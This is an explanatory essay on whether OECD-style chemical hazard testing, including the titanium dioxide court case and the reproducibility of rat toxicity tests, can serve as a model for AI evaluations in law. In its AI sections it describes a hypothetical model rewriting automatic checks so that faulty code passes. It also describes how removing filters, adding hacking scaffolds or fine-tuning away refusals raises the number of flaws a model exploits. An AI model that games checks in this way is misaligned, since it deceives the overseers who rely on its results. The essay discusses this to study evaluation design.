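# Standardized chemical hazard tests as a model for AI evaluations written into law

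## How chemical hazard tests and AI evaluations work

A chemical hazard test is a laboratory procedure that measures whether a substance can cause a particular harm and, usually, at what dose. Regulators use the results to decide how a company must label a chemical, how workers may handle it and whether anyone may sell it. Most of these tests follow written methods from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries that adopted its first set of methods in 1981. An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, and governments increasingly hope to use the results in a similar way, to decide whether a company may release a model or must take precautions first. Chemical regulators have had 45 years to learn what a test needs before regulators can rely on it, but it is less clear how much of their experience applies to AI.

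### One substance, from the laboratory to the label

A hypothetical company in the European Union (EU) wants to make five tonnes of a white powder a year. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register most substances they make or import in quantities of one tonne a year or more, and to supply more data for larger quantities. The powder is subject to the shortest list of required data, which covers physical and chemical properties, toxicity, and effects on the environment (reachonline.eu, *Annex VII*).

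The company must assess the existing evidence before it runs any new test. This evidence can include earlier experiments on cells or animals, records of human exposure, computer predictions based on the chemical structure, and data on chemically similar substances. The company may also skip a test on certain listed grounds if it states the reason. For example, a substance that corrodes the skin generally needs no test of acute toxicity. *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), a worked example from the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, covers almost the same case, an organic solid in quantities below ten tonnes a year. It adds that a company must submit all the relevant information it holds, even if it goes beyond the list.

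Suppose the search turns up nothing useful on acute oral toxicity, the harm from swallowing a single dose. This is an endpoint, the effect that a test measures. The company pays a laboratory to run one of the OECD's methods for that endpoint. The laboratory gives the powder to rats, watches them for two weeks, and estimates the dose that would kill half the rats given it. Say the estimate is 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

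That number determines the powder's hazard category. EU rules, which follow a United Nations scheme, put substances with an oral lethal dose above 50 and up to 300 milligrams per kilogram in category 3 for acute toxicity. The label must carry a skull and crossbones, the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed". If the estimate had been 400, the powder would be in category 4, and its label would carry an exclamation mark and "Harmful if swallowed". The boundary at 300 is a convention that officials chose, and they compare the test's estimate with it.

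Labels are the mildest consequence of toxicity tests. In *Reconstructing Global Governance Networks*, a sociological study of how the OECD writes its test methods, Herberg (2009) points out that restrictions and bans on single substances also depend heavily on these tests. Under REACH, substances "of very high concern" require authorisation, according to a summary by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. These include many substances that cause cancer or damage fertility.

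### Hazard, dose and risk

Sales of the powder go well and production passes ten tonnes a year. A longer list of data now applies, and it includes a study in which rats receive the substance every day for 28 days. The laboratory uses four groups of ten rats and looks for liver damage. These invented results show the usual pattern:

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Rats with liver damage, out of 10 |
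|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 250 | 9 |

The way the harm changes with the dose is the dose-response relationship. The highest dose at which the laboratory saw no harmful effect, here 10 milligrams, is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Regulators commonly start from this level and, as the glossary of the risk-assessment organization TERA describes, divide it by uncertainty factors to get a value for people. A typical choice is a factor of 10 because humans may be more sensitive than rats, and another factor of 10 because some humans are more sensitive than others. That gives 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 6 milligrams a day for a person who weighs 60 kilograms. (A regulator would probably add a further factor for the shortness of the study, which the example leaves out.)

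Two workers of that weight might handle the powder in different ways. One runs a closed production line and takes in half a milligram a day. The other tips the powder out of sacks by hand and takes in 30 milligrams a day. The hazard, meaning the substance's capacity to cause a given harm regardless of exposure, is the same for both, since the powder can damage the liver. Their exposure, the amount that reaches them, differs by a factor of 60. The first worker stays far below the 6-milligram value, while the second takes in five times that amount. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given the exposure, and the company can lower it with a dust mask or a sealed hopper without changing the powder.

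A no-observed-adverse-effect level depends on the experiment as well as the substance. If 10 milligrams a day damaged the liver in one rat out of ten, a group of ten rats would still show no damage about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The level also has to be one of the doses the laboratory picked, so the true threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere up to 50 milligrams. This dependence on the experiment is one reason why the number of animals and the spacing of doses cannot be left to each laboratory.

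The OECD's methods cover only hazard. *Chemical carcinogen safety testing*, a consensus paper by an OECD expert group, explains that the OECD programme leaves out exposure, which changes over a chemical's life cycle, and risk assessment, which varies between sectors and jurisdictions. This limited scope probably made agreement easier. Two governments can accept the same data on liver damage in rats while disagreeing about how much damage to tolerate or how many people handle the chemical by hand.

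### Why governments wanted common methods

*Regulating Chemical Risks and International Trade* (2018) recounts that until the 1970s, governments reviewed safety data before sale only for products meant to have biological effects, such as drugs and pesticides. With ordinary industrial chemicals, they mostly waited until problems appeared. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee described US practice the same way at a hearing in the late 1970s, saying that before the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, control of toxic chemicals meant reacting to products already in use.

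International work also began with individual substances. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* traces the organisation's work on chemicals to 1971, when it focused on a few substances known to be harmful, such as mercury. This work had an early success in 1973 with a decision to restrict polychlorobiphenyls (PCBs), a group of persistent industrial chemicals. By the middle of the decade, thousands of new chemical products were reaching the market each year, and member countries concluded that they could not keep up by addressing a few substances at a time. They needed shared tools for testing chemicals before sale.

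New national laws made the need more pressing. The US act required manufacturers to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical (Wunsch, 1981, *Trade Secret Confidentiality and Toxic Substances Regulation*). In 1979 the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a rule requiring a defined base set of data before a chemical could be marketed. A company selling the same chemical on both sides of the Atlantic would have to pay for a test twice if each authority insisted on its own version. The OECD estimates that a full set of tests for one new pesticide ingredient now costs about €21.5 million. Duplicate testing also uses up animals and scarce laboratory time, and a country can keep out foreign goods without a tariff by refusing foreign test data.

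Officials considered the trade problem from the start. The Community's member states authorized talks with Washington in May 1978, on an agenda of eleven topics that included common test methods, recognition of each other's data and accreditation of each other's laboratories. The European Commission's *Progress Report on Negotiations Between the European Community and the United States* (1981) listed agreement by February 1981 on test methods, principles of laboratory practice and a minimum set of data. The Commission also complained that EPA still wanted to impose its own test standards, which would put the whole exercise in doubt.

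The minimum set of data was the hardest part to keep. *Creating Regulatory Harmony*, a history of these negotiations, describes how the Europeans wanted a fixed base set of tests while the Americans preferred to decide case by case. OECD members chose the European approach in 1980. After Ronald Reagan's election, US industry associations lobbied their government to block it. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Minimum Pre-Marketing Set of Data* (1982) looks like a compromise. Its binding part requires only that "sufficient information" exist before a chemical goes on sale. It recommends a list of endpoints, including acute oral toxicity, skin and eye irritation, and the effects of 14 to 28 days of repeated doses, but countries may omit tests if they can justify it.

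Three other agreements held more firmly, and they still carry the system:

- The OECD Test Guidelines are written methods with enough detail for laboratories around the world to test chemicals in the same manner.
- The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice are a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report safety studies.
- Mutual acceptance of data, which rests on the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), obliges each participating country to accept, for assessment, data that laboratories in another produce under those guidelines and principles.

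### AI models and two kinds of evaluation

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The best known are language models, which write text and software and can increasingly carry out long tasks by operating other programs. Engineers don't program a model's abilities line by line, so even its developer has to test it to learn what it can do.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when evaluators make it perform as well as possible. For example, an evaluator might give a model 50 programs that each contain a known security flaw, let it use the tools a human attacker would use, and count how many flaws it exploits. A propensity evaluation tests how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it could do otherwise. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to repair a faulty program but let it edit the file of automatic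 checks as well. The model could then cheat by rewriting the checks so that the faulty program passes. The evaluator runs the task many times and counts how often the model cheats.

A high capability score is weak evidence about propensity. A model that can exploit most of the 50 flaws may never attack anything unless a user tells it to. A low score is better evidence, since a model that truly lacks an ability cannot have a tendency to use it.

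Results of this kind already have consequences, though the developer often chooses them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that Anthropic, a US developer, gave several organizations access to its unreleased model Mythos so that they could secure their systems, after finding that it could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. Laws and codes have also begun to rely on evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols, and a US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government testing. But no agreed protocol exists for most of the harms in question, and the roadmap, citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, notes that current techniques often fail to predict how models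 perform in the real world.

### Five conditions for a test that the law can use

The roadmap also argues that standardized evaluations would cut costs and make it easier for companies to operate across borders. Chemical officials hoped for similar benefits in the 1970s. Whether AI evaluations can deliver these benefits depends on five conditions, and a failure at any one of them can make the result useless to a regulator.

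1. An agreed endpoint. Everyone involved must mean the same effect. Death within two weeks of a single dose leaves little to argue about. "Able to help with a cyberattack" leaves a great deal, starting with what counts as help and for whom.

2. A repeatable method. Laboratories that test the same thing must get results close enough to lead to the same decision. If one laboratory put the powder's lethal dose at 200 milligrams and another put it at 400, the same sack would qualify for two different labels.

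3. A trustworthy laboratory. In chemicals the company that wants to sell the product usually pays for the test, and AI developers often test their own models. A regulator who was not in the room needs some way to check that the laboratory did what its report describes.

4. A duty to accept the data. Without one, a sound result from one country is merely a suggestion to the next, and the company may have to start again.

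5. A rule that attaches consequences. Someone must have the power to demand the test, and the result must change what a company may or must do. The US act of 1976 shows how the two halves can come apart. After a bad result EPA could ban a chemical, cap its production, forbid particular uses or require warnings, according to Wunsch's list. But to order a test on grounds of danger, the agency first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of harm before it could demand more. Creager, in *To Test or Not to Test*, concludes that the act did not in the end require any new testing of commercial chemicals. Congress gave EPA broader powers to order tests only in 2016.

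## What it means for a hazard to be an intrinsic property

EU chemical law attaches the consequences of a test result to the substance itself, regardless of who sells it or what they do with it. The carcinogen categories in the EU regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP) are intended for "substances which have an intrinsic property to cause cancer", according to *CLP criteria* (2025), a summary by the French national research centre, CNRS.

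The regulation does not define "intrinsic property", as RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, points out. The EU's courts have had to work out the meaning, and they addressed it early on in a dispute over nickel compounds. The challengers argued that the European Commission had ignored how people normally handle the substances. They said that some of the substances never left the laboratory, and that the Commission had relied on tests in which animals swallowed a substance that people were unlikely to swallow. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations legal database, the Court of Justice answered that the challengers had confused hazard with risk. An assessment of intrinsic properties may disregard where people use a substance, by what route it might reach them and how much of it does.

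A hazard is intrinsic if it belongs to the substance itself and not to the circumstances of its use. This definition is enough for easy cases, such as a toxic powder that keeps its skull-and-crossbones label even in a locked cupboard.

### Toxicity as a disposition

A sugar cube is soluble even while it is dry. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Toxicity is also a disposition. The powder's lethal dose of 200 milligrams per kilogram means that about half the rats given that dose would die, which is true even if no rat is ever exposed to the powder.

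A typical statement about an AI propensity has the same form as the one about the rats, with a trigger, a response and a rate. For example, if an evaluator asks this model to repair a faulty program and lets it edit the automatic checks, it will cheat in about 12% of runs. Chemical hazards are therefore dispositions too, so the fact that AI propensities are dispositions is no reason to think standard tests suit only chemicals. The role of chance is no reason either, since chance also affects the chemical test, where half the rats survive.

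Both dispositions can also be intrinsic. A common philosophical test is whether an exact copy of the thing would share the property. An exact copy of the powder would be just as toxic, and an exact copy of the model would cheat as often in the same setting. Exposure fails this test, and so does a sack's price, because two identical sacks can sell for different amounts in different towns.

The important difference between dispositions is how many kinds of trigger and response they have. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 about single-track dispositions, which have one kind of each. Sugar's solubility is roughly single-track, since sugar dissolves when put in water. Generosity is multi-track. A generous person may lend money, stay late to help a colleague or let a rival take the credit, so no single occasion is the definitive test of generosity.

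Toxicity as a whole is also multi-track, since one substance may kill when swallowed, blister the skin on contact and cause tumours after years of inhalation. Toxicologists made it testable by dividing it into narrow hazards, each with its own route, duration and endpoint. Acute oral toxicity is about as close to single-track as biology allows. Some AI capabilities can be divided in a similar way, such as whether a model can exploit a particular security flaw with a particular set of tools. A propensity to deceive users is much harder to divide, because almost any conversation could trigger it.

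### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, plastics, paper, cosmetics and toys. The dispute over whether it causes cancer concerns the fine dust, not the dried paint on a door. When rats inhale a lot of this dust, particles settle deep in the lung, where scavenger cells normally engulf and remove them. With enough dust, the cells cannot keep up. The particles accumulate, the lung becomes chronically inflamed, and tumours can develop. Toxicologists call this condition lung overload. RIVM explains that scientists still disagree about whether this could happen in people. Some argue that rat lungs respond differently and that humans are unlikely to inhale enough dust.

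France proposed in May 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In September 2017, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment, the expert panel that advises on classifications, supported only the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, according to the General Court's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). The Commission adopted that weaker classification in October 2019.

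The titanium dioxide entry in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/217* (2020) based the cancer classification on the dust's physical form more than on the chemical itself. The classification applied only to powder in which at least 1% of the material consisted of particles no more than 10 micrometres across. According to one note, the hazard arises when someone inhales enough dust to significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles. Another note required companies to evaluate fibres, and particles with modified surface chemistry, separately. The cancer classification did not cover liquid paint, but if the paint contained enough fine particles, its label had to warn that spraying could form hazardous droplets.

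Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. On 23 November 2022 the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, annulled the classification on two independent grounds. Both appear in *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

One ground concerned the reliability of the Heinrich study, an experiment in rats on which the committee had relied heavily. Toxicologists widely accept that such a study is informative only if lung overload was not excessive. To estimate the overload, the committee needed the volume of dust in the lungs, which is its mass divided by its density. It used the density of single titanium dioxide particles. But very small particles clump together with gaps between them, so the clumps are less dense and the same mass takes up more room. For example,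 using invented figures, 10 milligrams of dust fill 2.5 cubic millimetres at a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre, but 6.25 cubic millimetres at a density of 1.6. The court found that the committee had not accounted for this clumping, which made its conclusion that the overload was acceptable implausible.

The other ground was the meaning of "intrinsic property". The General Court read the phrase literally, as "properties which a substance has in and of itself". It noted that the hazard came only from particles in a certain form, physical state, size and quantity, and only when they overloaded the lung. The committee had probably weakened the Commission's case by describing the hazard in its opinion as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

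France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, recommended that the court overturn the judgment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, an industry-friendly analysis from the law firm Fieldfisher, quotes the opinion at length. Ćapeta wrote that courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists", and that the General Court had replaced the committee's scientific judgment with its own. Ćapeta also favoured reading "intrinsic properties" broadly, to cover "hazards emanating from a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use", arguing that CLP exists to protect health and that a narrow reading would leave some real dangers without a label. Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *EU Advocate General Recommends Overturning Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, report that Ćapeta rejected the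 General Court's view that a minimum inhaled quantity, or inflammation from accumulated dust, made the hazard extrinsic.

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, relying only on a narrower version of the General Court's ground about the study. According to *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court had exceeded its powers by deciding for itself which density was appropriate. But the annulment could stand because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. Kila quotes the court's finding that nothing in the committee's opinion showed it had duly considered clumping when it chose the density.

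The Court of Justice did not decide what "intrinsic property" means. It treated the General Court's discussion of the term as added for completeness, so the annulment would have stood even if that discussion was wrong. In a commentary on the ruling, Bailleux notes that the court did not address difficult questions about the term. The trade magazine European Coatings wrongly reported that the Court of Justice had confirmed the view that titanium dioxide has no intrinsic carcinogenic properties.

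The annulment does not show that the dust is safe, either. RIVM still supports the classification as a precaution. BfR's *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification*, from Germany's federal risk assessment institute, describes the evidence on cancer and genetic damage as complex and inconclusive. The EU had already banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its food safety authority could not rule out genetic damage. The court rejected the committee's account of why it trusted one study. If AI evaluations gain legal force, developers' lawyers will probably look for similar gaps, such as an unexplained setting in the deciding test.

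### The chemical or the powder

No higher court has confirmed or overturned the General Court's reading of "intrinsic property". The part of that reading about quantity is weak. Every poison is harmful only above some dose, and the white powder would probably do nothing to a rat that swallowed a few grains. If the need for a minimum dose made a hazard extrinsic, hardly any substance would have an intrinsic one. That view would also be hard to reconcile with the nickel ruling, under which exposure levels do not matter to the assessment of a hazard.

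A stronger argument is that other poorly soluble dusts of low toxicity have the same effect, as the General Court observed. If almost any such dust can overload a rat's lungs and lead to tumours, the chemistry of titanium dioxide explains very little, and the hazard seems to belong to fine insoluble dust in general. The court used this point to distinguish titanium dioxide from other classified substances. Regulators had considered particle size for some of those too, but properties specific to the substance had been decisive.

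Under the copying test, the hazard is intrinsic to the powder, not to the chemical. An exact copy of the dust would be just as dangerous to inhale, but a fist-sized lump of the same chemical would not be, because nobody can inhale it. Much of the disagreement between the General Court and the Advocate General can be understood as a disagreement about whether the label describes the powder or the chemical.

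Other parts of the EU system give some support to treating the powder's hazard as intrinsic. REACH Online's *Article 9*, a copy of the CLP provision, requires companies to consider the forms or physical states in which they sell a substance when they classify it. According to draft ECHA guidance, physical form and particle size can significantly affect toxicity by inhalation. A cancer label must name the route of exposure if the evidence conclusively proves that no other route causes the hazard, so a hazard can depend on inhalation and still count as intrinsic.

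The same problem arises across nanomaterials, whose particles measure roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A solid cube one centimetre wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide, the same material has a surface area of 600 square metres. Its chemical formula is unchanged, but far more of it can react with whatever it touches, and the particles can reach places in the body that a larger grain cannot. Particles that are separate in one liquid may also clump in another, so two laboratories that prepare samples from the same jar differently may in effect test different materials. RIVM's newsletter on advanced materials has an item on how preparation affects measured toxicity.

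In practice, the solution is to describe the material in more detail than its formula does. The Cobalt Institute, an industry body, describes a calculation for cobalt powders based on the particle sizes in a powder and the chance that particles of each size will reach the deep lung. The result determines the powder's classification, and only an animal test on that powder can overrule it. This takes more work than looking up a name in a list, but it lets officials classify two powders of the same chemical differently without deciding whether particle size is part of the chemical's nature.

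### What counts as the test item for an AI model

A laboratory report on a chemical identifies the test item, which is the material the laboratory tested. A report on an AI evaluation also needs to identify its test item, but several different things could count as one.

The most basic part of an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A model often has hundreds of billions of them, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. The weights contain what the model has learned, but they do nothing until other software runs them. A commercial product adds safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests. The model may also run in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A scaffold may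 enable a model that could otherwise only describe an attack to carry it out.

Suppose an evaluator gives the 50 programs with known security flaws to one model in four different arrangements. The figures are invented:

| What the evaluator tests | Flaws exploited, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The public product, with refusals and filters | 1 |
| The same weights without the filters | 5 |
| The same weights without the filters, in a scaffold with hacking tools | 21 |
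| The weights after further training to stop refusals, in the same scaffold | 34 |

All four results are correct, but each describes the model in a particular arrangement, not the model alone. Saying that the model exploits 21 flaws without describing the arrangement is incomplete, just as it is incomplete to say that titanium dioxide causes cancer without mentioning dust.

Which row matters depends on the decision. If a company wants to publish the weights, a regulator should look at the last row, since users can leave out the filters and train the model further. If the weights stay on the company's servers, the first row is more relevant. The regulator would also want to know how easily users can get around the safeguards and how well the company protects the weights from theft.

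The further training in the last row, called fine-tuning, uses a relatively small set of examples and changes the model's weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new test item. Switching off a filter does not, because the filter leaves the model unchanged, as the worker's dust mask leaves the powder unchanged. Philosophers would say that the filter masks the model's disposition, just as packing material keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

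Refusal training is harder to classify. It changes the model's weights, as a coating changes a particle, but a short round of fine-tuning can often undo it and leave the underlying ability intact. The titanium dioxide entry required a separate evaluation of particles with modified surface chemistry. A similar rule for AI would need a threshold for how large a change requires a new evaluation, because developers update their models often and customers fine-tune them, so a full evaluation each time would be impractical. Yet the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect, since a few examples of the right kind can change a model more than many harmless ones.

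### Testing the model or testing its uses

The closest parallel to a chemical hazard test is an evaluation of a model's weights with the outside safeguards switched off. Weights are easier to test than chemicals in one respect, because two copies can be identical in a way that two batches of a chemical cannot. A short digital fingerprint computed from the files can show whether the evaluator tested the version that the company later released.

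Such an evaluation also leaves out the circumstances of use, as a hazard test leaves out exposure. A developer's claim that its customers would never ask the model to attack a hospital may be a good argument about risk, but it has no bearing on what the model can do. It resembles the argument the court rejected in the nickel case. Separating hazard from use also saves work, because a bank, a school and a software company that use the same model can all start from one set of hazard results and then assess their own situations.

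The parallel is imperfect because model weights cannot do anything without other software. Evaluators have to choose the prompts, tools and computing budget (the problem of elicitation), much as toxicologists choose the species and the dose. But scaffolds improve within months, much faster than laboratory rats change. A model that exploits 21 flaws this year might exploit 30 next year with the same weights and better tools. The model arguably had the ability all along, as a disposition that nobody yet knew how to trigger. A regulator who relied on the earlier score would still have underestimated the model, so evaluators need to report the date and describe the scaffold with the score.

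Technologies with many uses raise a more basic objection. In December 2024 Microsoft, which sells AI products and so has a stake in the answer, gathered experts from eight fields to learn how each field tests for danger. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* singles out genome editing and nanoscience as comparisons for general-purpose technologies. The experts said that in both fields it is difficult to set risk thresholds or design evaluations in the abstract, and that risks are easier to see and assess once the technology is applied to a particular use. A gene-editing tool might correct a blood disorder in one patient or alter an embryo and its descendants. A laboratory test of how precisely the tool cuts DNA is relevant to both uses, but its result doesn't determine how much error is tolerable in either.

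The best reply is that this objection is mainly about risk. Ordinary chemicals also have many uses. The same solvent may go into glue, paint remover and a factory's degreasing tank, with very different exposures, but regulators do not order a new cancer study for each use. They rely on a single hazard result to identify which uses deserve attention. For some AI harms, regulators also cannot wait to see how a model will be used, because someone who steals its weights will not disclose the intended use.

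This reply is strong when the ability is the hardest part of the harm to obtain, as with finding unknown flaws in widely used software, but weak when the harm comes from the setting. A model that ranks job applicants might produce fair results at one employer and unfair results at another, depending on who applies and what the employer does with the ranking. A test of the weights could reveal a bias in how the model processes certain names, but it couldn't establish whether either employer's hiring is fair.

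Microsoft recommends testing both models and the systems built around them, which is fairly close to how chemical regulators combine hazard with exposure. That still leaves open which test should trigger legal consequences. According to the overview, aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and medicines have strict tests before approval, while the results of cybersecurity tests and bank stress tests may serve more to inform people about risk than to trigger enforcement. Its experts also agreed that early design choices are difficult to undo. If an AI law requires a test of "the model" without specifying which of the four arrangements it means, years later a court may have to choose one, after companies have built their products around another.

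## What a test guideline fixes and how well its results repeat

Chemical regulators avoid this problem by writing down the arrangement before anyone runs the test. For acute oral toxicity, they use documents such as the OECD's test guideline 423, *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001). Much of the 14-page guideline covers details that would otherwise differ between laboratories.

### What the laboratory must do

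The test normally uses young female rats, because females are usually slightly more sensitive when the sexes differ. The rats must be 8 to 12 weeks old and similar in weight. They spend at least five days getting used to the laboratory, in a room kept at about 22°C with 12 hours of light a day. After a night without food, each rat receives a single dose through a tube into the stomach.

The laboratory may use only doses of 5, 50, 300 or 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. These are boundaries between hazard categories in the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme on which the EU bases its labels. The laboratory gives three rats one of these doses, and the number that die determines what it does next. It starts with the dose most likely to kill some of them, or with 300 if it knows nothing about the substance. Before it doses the next group, it must be confident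 that the rats still alive in the previous group will survive.

Staff watch the rats closely on the first day and then daily, for 14 days in total. They weigh the rats every week and dissect all of them at the end, including the survivors.

The guideline also defines what counts as a death. Staff must humanely kill any rat that is dying or in severe and lasting distress and count it as a death. Otherwise, a laboratory that stepped in early might report fewer deaths than one that waited. The final report must give the result for each rat, the purity and physical form of the substance, the strain and diet of the rats, and the reason for the starting dose.

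The guideline also leaves some choices open. A laboratory may use any common strain of rat, dissolve the substance in water or oil, and extend the observation period if the rats are slow to recover. In *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* (2026), Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues explain that OECD guidelines deliberately allow this kind of flexibility and are not complete operating procedures.

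### One powder, from nine rats to a legal category

The guideline includes a flowchart for each starting dose. Suppose the laboratory knows nothing about the white powder from the earlier example, so it starts at 300 milligrams. These are the invented results:

| Step | Dose (mg per kg) | Deaths, out of 3 rats | What the laboratory does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3 | Tries the next lower dose |
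| 2 | 50 | 0 | Repeats the dose with three more rats |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | Stops |

The powder killed most of the rats at 300 milligrams and few at 50, so the flowchart puts it in category 3, which in the EU means the skull-and-crossbones label. For this pattern of deaths, the flowchart also gives a rough lethal dose of 200 milligrams, though the method isn't designed to calculate a precise one. Two officials who disagreed about how dangerous the powder was would still have to assign it the same category based on the results from these nine rats.

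Repeating the test on another nine rats might produce a different result. Suppose 300 milligrams of the powder has a 70% chance of killing each rat. Then at most one rat in a group of three dies about 22% of the time, and this happens in two groups in a row about 5% of the time. The laboratory would then test 2,000 milligrams, which would probably kill most of the rats, and the powder would be placed in category 4, with the milder label. For a substance whose true lethal dose is exactly 300 milligrams, the chance of being placed in category 4 is about 25%. Two laboratories can therefore follow the guideline exactly and still classify the same substance differently. Using more rats would make this less likely, but the method is designed to use few.

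### How a guideline comes to exist

A member country usually starts the process by proposing a new method or a change to an old one. The proposal goes to a working party of national coordinators, who represent their governments in the OECD's test guideline programme. If they accept the project, experts draft the method and collect evidence that it works. The coordinators then have to approve the final text by consensus, so each government has a say before it has to accept other countries' data from the new test.

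Collecting the evidence is called validation. The OECD's main advice on it, Guidance Document 34, came out in 2005 after seven years of work. Validators who follow it check whether a method is reliable, meaning that the same laboratory and other laboratories can reproduce its results, and whether it is relevant, meaning that the results provide information about the effect regulators care about. The length of a rat's tail, for example, can be measured very reliably but is irrelevant to whether a powder is poisonous.

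The usual way to check reliability between laboratories is a ring trial, in which a coordinator sends the same samples to at least three laboratories. The laboratories follow the same written procedure without knowing what the samples are. The samples are reference substances, whose effects are already known from animals or people, so the trial also shows how many harmful substances the test detects and how many harmless ones it clears. For tests of skin and eye irritation, each laboratory has sometimes had to test as many as 24 substances. Typical targets were 85% agreement within a laboratory and 80% between laboratories.

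Ring trials often uncover unexpected problems. In one case, plastic laboratory ware from the same company differed between regions. In other trials, shipments arrived late or laboratories interpreted the written instructions differently. A developer working in only one laboratory would probably have missed these problems.

The OECD says that validation can take "a couple of years or more", and adoption can add several years. One skin allergy test took three years, including the ring trial and formal adoption. For two other tests, most of the delay came after the experiments were over. KeratinoSens, also a skin allergy test, completed its ring trial in less than a year, by early 2010, but the OECD did not adopt it until 2015. The laboratory work for a test that uses fish gill cells took less than two years, and adoption followed five years later.

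Validating one method costs roughly €200,000 to €500,000 in laboratory expenses, not counting staff, according to the OECD. That is at most about 2% of the €21.5 million cost of a full set of tests for one new pesticide ingredient. Developers still struggle to find the money, because the benefits are spread across many companies and governments while someone has to pay at the start. Small companies need investors, and academic researchers gain little from repeating an experiment many times, since journals rarely publish such work. In 2023 the OECD called for urgent public funding.

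### Replacing the old lethal-dose test

The OECD's original test for acute oral toxicity, test guideline 401, typically used 20 or more rats to estimate the lethal dose. In guidance on its replacements, the OECD (2001) described guideline 401 as the test most heavily criticised on animal welfare grounds.

Researchers in Germany had described the stepwise method of guideline 423 by 1986. They published a national validation study in 1992 and an international one in 1994, both comparing the method's results with known lethal doses. The OECD adopted the method in 1996 as an alternative to the old test. It revised the guideline in 2001, mainly because governments had agreed on new category boundaries and experts had concluded that testing one sex was normally enough.

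Two other methods became available alongside it. The fixed dose procedure, described in the OECD's *Test No. 420* (2002), avoids doses that are likely to kill. The up-and-down procedure, guideline 425, usually doses one rat at a time, at least 48 hours apart. The next rat gets about 3.2 times as much if the last one survived, and correspondingly less if it died. A computer then estimates the lethal dose and its margin of error. The full procedure is in *Relevant Federal Acute Oral Toxicity Regulations and Testing Guidelines* (2006), a collection from ICCVAM, the US government committee on alternatives to animal tests.

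The OECD deleted guideline 401 at the end of 2002, about 16 years after the first publication on the stepwise method. The EU's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2004) put that method into European law. In the United States, EPA's rule *TSCA acute oral toxicity* allows all three alternatives in place of the traditional test.

The new methods use fewer animals, but their results fit the same scale of lethal doses, so regulators can use old and new results side by side. A replacement that measured something else would have been much harder to introduce, because regulators would have had no clear way to fit thousands of existing results into the new system.

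### How often the oral test gives the same category

The best evidence on how well the oral test repeats comes from chemicals that laboratories have tested more than once. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, collected 7,574 results for 2,441 such chemicals from public databases. They found that, on average, a second study had only about a 60% chance of putting a chemical in the same hazard category as the first.

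The disagreements were usually small, as their figures for the GHS categories show:

| Category in one study | Same category in another | Neighbouring category | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most toxic) | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| 3 | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 5 (least toxic) | 75% | 24% | 1% |

For a chemical in category 3, like the white powder, there was a 29% chance that another study would put it in category 4. Karmaus and colleagues also estimated a margin of uncertainty for a single lethal dose, equal to a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. For the powder's 200 milligrams, that gives a range of about 115 to 350, which includes the boundary at 300, so one study isn't enough to determine which of the two labels is correct.

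The test is much better at telling very different chemicals apart. The lethal doses in the dataset ran from 0.02 to 10,000 milligrams per kilogram, a 500,000-fold range, so an error of a factor of 1.7 is small by comparison. A few chemicals had far larger discrepancies. Iridium tetrachloride, for example, had one lethal dose of about 5 milligrams per kilogram and another of 1,560.

The 60% figure is probably somewhat too low. The databases rarely identified the original study, so when a chemical had several identical results, the researchers kept only one in case the others were copies, which must have removed some real agreement. They also had to assume that the studies followed standard guidelines, because most records did not describe the rats or the procedure.

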